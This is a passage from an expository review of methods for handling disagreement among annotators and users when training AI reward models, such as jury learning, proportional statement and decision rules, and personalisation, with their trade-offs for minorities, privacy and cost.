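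Halpern and colleagues used four datasets with several judgments per comparison, ranging from 3,217 comparisons of Reddit summaries to 263,256 comparisons judged by automated scores instead of annotators. They trained eight reward models on each dataset, fitting each new model to the error left by the earlier ones. On new prompts, two to four models together had a lower error than any single model that always takes one side could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

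This shows that the method works on real disagreement, but the single model it was compared with could predict only one side each time. The experiments therefore don't show that a set of models predicts the split better than one Bradley-Terry model would. They also can't show which people gained. The models in each set ranked answers differently, but that doesn't show that each ranking belongs to a real group of people.

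### Predicting every annotator

A developer who knows who made each judgment can model the annotators individually and then choose whose predictions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this for detecting toxic comments. Its model combines representations of the comment, the annotator, and each demographic group the annotator belongs to. The developer decides how to fill 12 jury seats, for example by reserving four for Black women and two for conservative men. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median result.

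Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments rated from 0 to 4, with at least 20 ratings from each annotator. On new comments, the average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.90 for a pooled model, 0.81 for a version given only people's groups, and 0.61 for the full model. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual, which is consistent with the later evidence on demographic buckets.

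A jury can still outvote a minority. If 5% of annotators recognise a slur, 54% of randomly drawn 12-person juries will include nobody who does, and taking the median of many juries removes the influence of the few that include several. Gordon and colleagues therefore let the developer change some seats according to the subject of the comment, for instance by reserving six for members of the group the comment mentions. This helps if the dataset contains enough members of that group. When moderators of online communities designed juries for the study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seats because too few people in the dataset had the requested combination of attributes.

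"Jury Learning" analysed 16 juries whose share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the original annotator pool. These juries changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, but nobody tested whether the new decisions were better. The method has whoever runs the system choose the jurors explicitly, and that person could also use it to exclude a group.

Later models use the same basic design. The common version, described in the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), gives each annotator a separate final layer, as in the tests of demographic buckets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that instead sends each judgment to two or three specialised components, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. On the toxicity data, the new model had a lower error than jury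 learning in every demographic group. Only 40% of annotators in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% or more in the other four datasets, which may explain why jury learning did badly. On chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, the new model did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model.

Annotator models may work worst for people who often disagree with others, who need them most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) compared several kinds of annotator model across a large collection of datasets and found that they generally predict people better when those people tend to agree with others. The models were not significantly better at predicting annotators who had supplied more labels. This suggests that collecting more labels from unusual annotators won't necessarily close the gap, though some of them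 may be hard to predict just because they are inconsistent.

Because individual models borrow from other people's data, they may in effect group similar people and erase unusual or intersectional views, as Gordon and colleagues warn. A developer can check for this with the "support rate" from *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalised reward models. The support rate measures how often other users agree with a given user's choices. If the model is less accurate for users with lower support rates, it is treating unusual people too much like everyone else.

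### A share of the statements

Projects that choose a list of statements can give minorities a share of the list without identifying them first. Suppose 100 participants will choose five statements. Sixty of them approve all the statements of type A, 25 approve only type B, and 15 approve only type C. Choosing the five most approved statements fills the list with type A. A balanced rule assigns each place to 20 people. It picks the statement with the most supporters, sets 20 of them aside as represented, and counts again among everyone else:

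| Type of statement | Supporters | Places by number of approvals | Places under the balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Filled by another method | – | 0 | 1 |

After four places are filled, no remaining statement has 20 unrepresented supporters, so the last place goes to a statement chosen some other way, possibly at random. The 15 supporters of type C are not guaranteed a place, although they would be if the list had seven statements.

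Justified representation, the test used in the audit of outputs, is weaker than this. Hafid and colleagues point out that in earlier work, one or two statements in a list of eight were typically enough to satisfy it. In February 2026 they tested rules based on justified representation, the balanced condition, and a version of the balanced condition that also avoids similar statements. They compared these with rules that choose statements by total approvals, by the lowest approval in any political group (bridging), or by variety alone.

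Their data came from Remesh discussions in which between 105 and 307 Americans answered six questions about protest. They used five measures:

- the share of participants who approve nothing on the list
- the median of that share across political groups
- the best "lowest approval in any group" that a listed statement achieves, as a measure of consensus
- the distance from the most poorly covered omitted statement to the nearest listed one
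- the share of listed statements that repeat others

The balanced rule that avoids similar statements typically left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had two or three statements. On longer lists, choosing for variety alone sometimes did better than the representation rules without a variety condition. Choosing by total approvals represented people about as well as a random list, or worse. Bridging did better than total approvals but usually worse than the representation rules.

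Bridging produced the highest consensus, as expected of a method that maximises it. The representation rules produced less consensus, but about as much as choosing by total approvals. A short list can therefore represent more people and still include a statement that most groups like, if one exists. The conflict is over the remaining places, which can go either to more widely acceptable statements or to statements that represent people who have none on the list yet.

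The evidence is limited because only two of the six questions divided people enough to make the selection difficult, and Remesh had predicted many of the votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar results with complete votes from a British study, although choosing by total approvals did best when the list had only one statement. That study's groups had only five people each, so it provides little evidence about small minorities. The findings on repetition deserve less weight because the reported cut-off treats two statements as near-duplicates even if 80% of participants voted differently on them.

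Proportional selection also works better for reports than for rules, because a constitution that includes both sides of a dispute doesn't specify which side the model should follow.

### A share of the decisions

When the same people face many decisions, a minority can win some of them outright. Chandak and colleagues studied rules under which a group of 30% that agrees every time should get at least 30% of the decisions. Under the stronger versions, a group of the same size that agrees only half the time should get about 15%. (Formally, at least one member of the group must approve that many decisions in the strongest version. If the members vote identically, they all do.)

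The Method of Equal Shares preserves minority preferences by giving everyone an equal amount of imaginary money to spend on decisions. Suppose 100 people face ten decisions, with 70 always on one side and 30 on the other. Each person gets one credit, and each decision costs ten credits. The 70 each spend a seventh of a credit per decision, so they run out after winning seven. The 30 then win the other three, each spending a third of a credit per decision.

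Under this method, the minority would wait until the last three decisions to win any. Under Sequential Phragmén, the winners of each decision share a load of one, and each decision goes to the side whose members would then have the lightest total load. The 30 therefore win their first decision in round three and their second in round six. This rule can be used without knowing how many decisions are coming, but its guarantee is weaker in some respects. Proportional Approval Voting counts a person's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and chooses the outcomes that maximise the total across everyone. It has the strongest guarantee of the three, but it requires everyone's votes on all the decisions in advance.

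Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time, with almost no loss in average satisfaction. In the Moral Machine experiment, where a pooled model mostly behaved like a majority vote, all five rules designed to be proportional gave better results for the least satisfied quarter of countries. But each country cast a single vote, so people outvoted within their own country gained nothing directly.

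These rules give every decision equal weight, so a minority could win three decisions about a chatbot's tone and lose the one about whether it may repeat insults aimed at them. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance as an extension, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate how much an issue matters to them. Proportionality also works poorly for matters of fact. If 5% of raters recognise a slur, letting them decide one case in 20 would leave the other 19 to people who don't know the word.

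### Dropping the common answer

Many preferences don't require a common decision. One user can get short answers and another long ones. The six people who dislike jokes about illness can avoid them without stopping anyone else from enjoying them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on averages serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that personalisation can help people with uncommon preferences without making the system worse for anyone else. It cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

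The claim that nobody loses holds only if the system identifies people's preferences accurately. *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model that infers a user's tastes from a few earlier choices, predicted new choices with 73% accuracy after three of them. Suppose a system were right for 73% of people on both sides of the 70/30 split. Out of 100 people, it would satisfy 51 in the majority and 22 in the minority, or 73 in total, compared with 70 if everyone got A. The 22 in the minority would gain, but 19 in the majority would lose. Letting users correct the system, as Gârbacea recommends, would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

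A stronger objection is that the user is often not the only person affected. If a user asks for a message humiliating a colleague, personalisation can learn what the user likes, but it doesn't take the colleague's preferences into account. Similarly, a content filter can hide a slur from readers who don't want to see it, but it can't settle whether a platform should host a post that exposes someone to harassment, because that decision applies to everyone.

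Gârbacea accepts this limit and would allow personalisation of style, tone and level of detail, require safeguards for value-laden subjects, and apply the same standards of factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties for everyone. This division is sensible, but people disagree about where its boundaries lie, for example whether a joke about a religion is a matter of taste or a harm. Gârbacea suggests settling such limits through transparent deliberation that people can contest, which again requires combining conflicting preferences into one rule. Personalisation removes many disputes from that process, but those that remain are often the most serious.

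### Which losses remain?

Each method helps with some of the losses that grouping can cause, but none of them brings in people who never took part:

| Method | Outvoted within a group | Placed in the wrong group | No group for a shared preference | Excluded beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Minority answers keep a share of the models | Annotators need no group, but a user may get the wrong model | Better for large minorities; rare views may get no model | No help |
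| Jury of individual models | Can happen again within the jury | Less likely, but predictions may be worse for unusual people | Seats can combine attributes if the data include enough people | No help |
| Proportional selection | Large enough minorities get a place | Doesn't arise if the rule uses individual votes | No name needed, but the group must be large enough | No help |
| Proportional repeated decisions | Minorities win some decisions | Doesn't arise if individuals vote | No name needed, but small groups wait longer | No help |
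| Personalisation | Avoided for private matters | The system may misread a user | Possible if the model can represent the preference | New users can add their preferences; affected non-users can't |

### What the methods cost

How much data a method needs from each person depends on how much it uses data from other people. Pairwise calibration needs only one judgment per person, but several people must judge each comparison. Jury learning used at least 20 labels from each annotator. P-GenRM's accuracy rose from 60% with one earlier choice to 73% with three, and a fourth did not raise it further. *PerSPL* (2026) needs fewer labels because it adds predicted preferences over a shared pool of unlabelled answers, and it had the highest average accuracy on four benchmarks.

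Such small numbers are possible because the model has already learned from other users which preferences tend to go together. If everyone answered the same three two-way comparisons, there would be only eight possible patterns of answers. With so little information about each person, a system can recognise familiar types, but it will often mistake someone with a new combination of preferences for one of them. Relying on other people's data therefore brings back some of the problems of grouping, even if nobody is explicitly assigned to a group.

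Pairwise calibration protects privacy best of these methods, because it needs no record of who made each judgment. But nobody can later check how well it serves a particular group unless the developer also collects identified judgments. Jury learning may need details such as sexual orientation, and a rare combination of attributes can identify someone even without a name. Gordon and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds noise so that outsiders can't tell whether any one person's data are present. That noise would also tend to obscure the views of a group with only two or three members. Personalisation collects more personal data over time, and Gârbacea warns that a system could infer a user's politics or health from seemingly harmless preferences and use that information to manipulate them.

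Computation is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Eight reward models take roughly eight training runs, and training a separate chatbot for each adds more. Personalised systems can store a small add-on for each user instead of a full model, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these from one graphics processor. Selecting statements takes little computation for a few hundred people, but checking the balanced condition exactly becomes impractical for large consultations. Proportional Approval Voting was slow enough that Chandak and colleagues left out districts with more than 10,000 voters, though a faster approximate version keeps the same guarantee.

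Proportional methods also give people a reason to answer tactically. Suppose everyone agrees on one of the decisions in the ten-decision example. If they all say so, each person spends a tenth of a credit on it, and the 30 then have enough for only two of the nine disputed decisions. If the 30 pretend not to care about the decision everyone agrees on, the other 70 cover it and the 30 have enough for three. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can prevent people from ever gaining by answering dishonestly. The gain here is limited, whereas under a max-min rule one person's exaggeration can sometimes determine the result.

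These methods give influence to small groups whose demands should be rejected, and this drawback is the hardest to limit. Suppose 5% of participants want a chatbot to insult immigrants. If they act together, they can claim 5% of the weight in a calibrated set, one of 20 statements, or one decision in 20. With unrestricted personalisation, each of them gets a chatbot that insults immigrants.

Halpern and colleagues offer a partial safeguard for pairwise calibration. They prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree with people most often without losing too much calibration. But the disagreement rate measures how rare a view is, not how harmful it is. If 5% of people disagree with the other 95% on every comparison, their model disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority's model. A strict cut-off would remove the minority's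 model whether the 5% wanted to insult people or were the only ones who recognised an insult.

The developer therefore needs a reason other than rarity to exclude a demand, such as evidence that meeting it would harm people outside the group. The people who would be harmed are often the best source of that evidence. Once the developer has ruled out the harmful options, a proportional rule can divide influence over the rest. Applying the rule first would give the people who want to insult immigrants some influence over whether to allow those insults.
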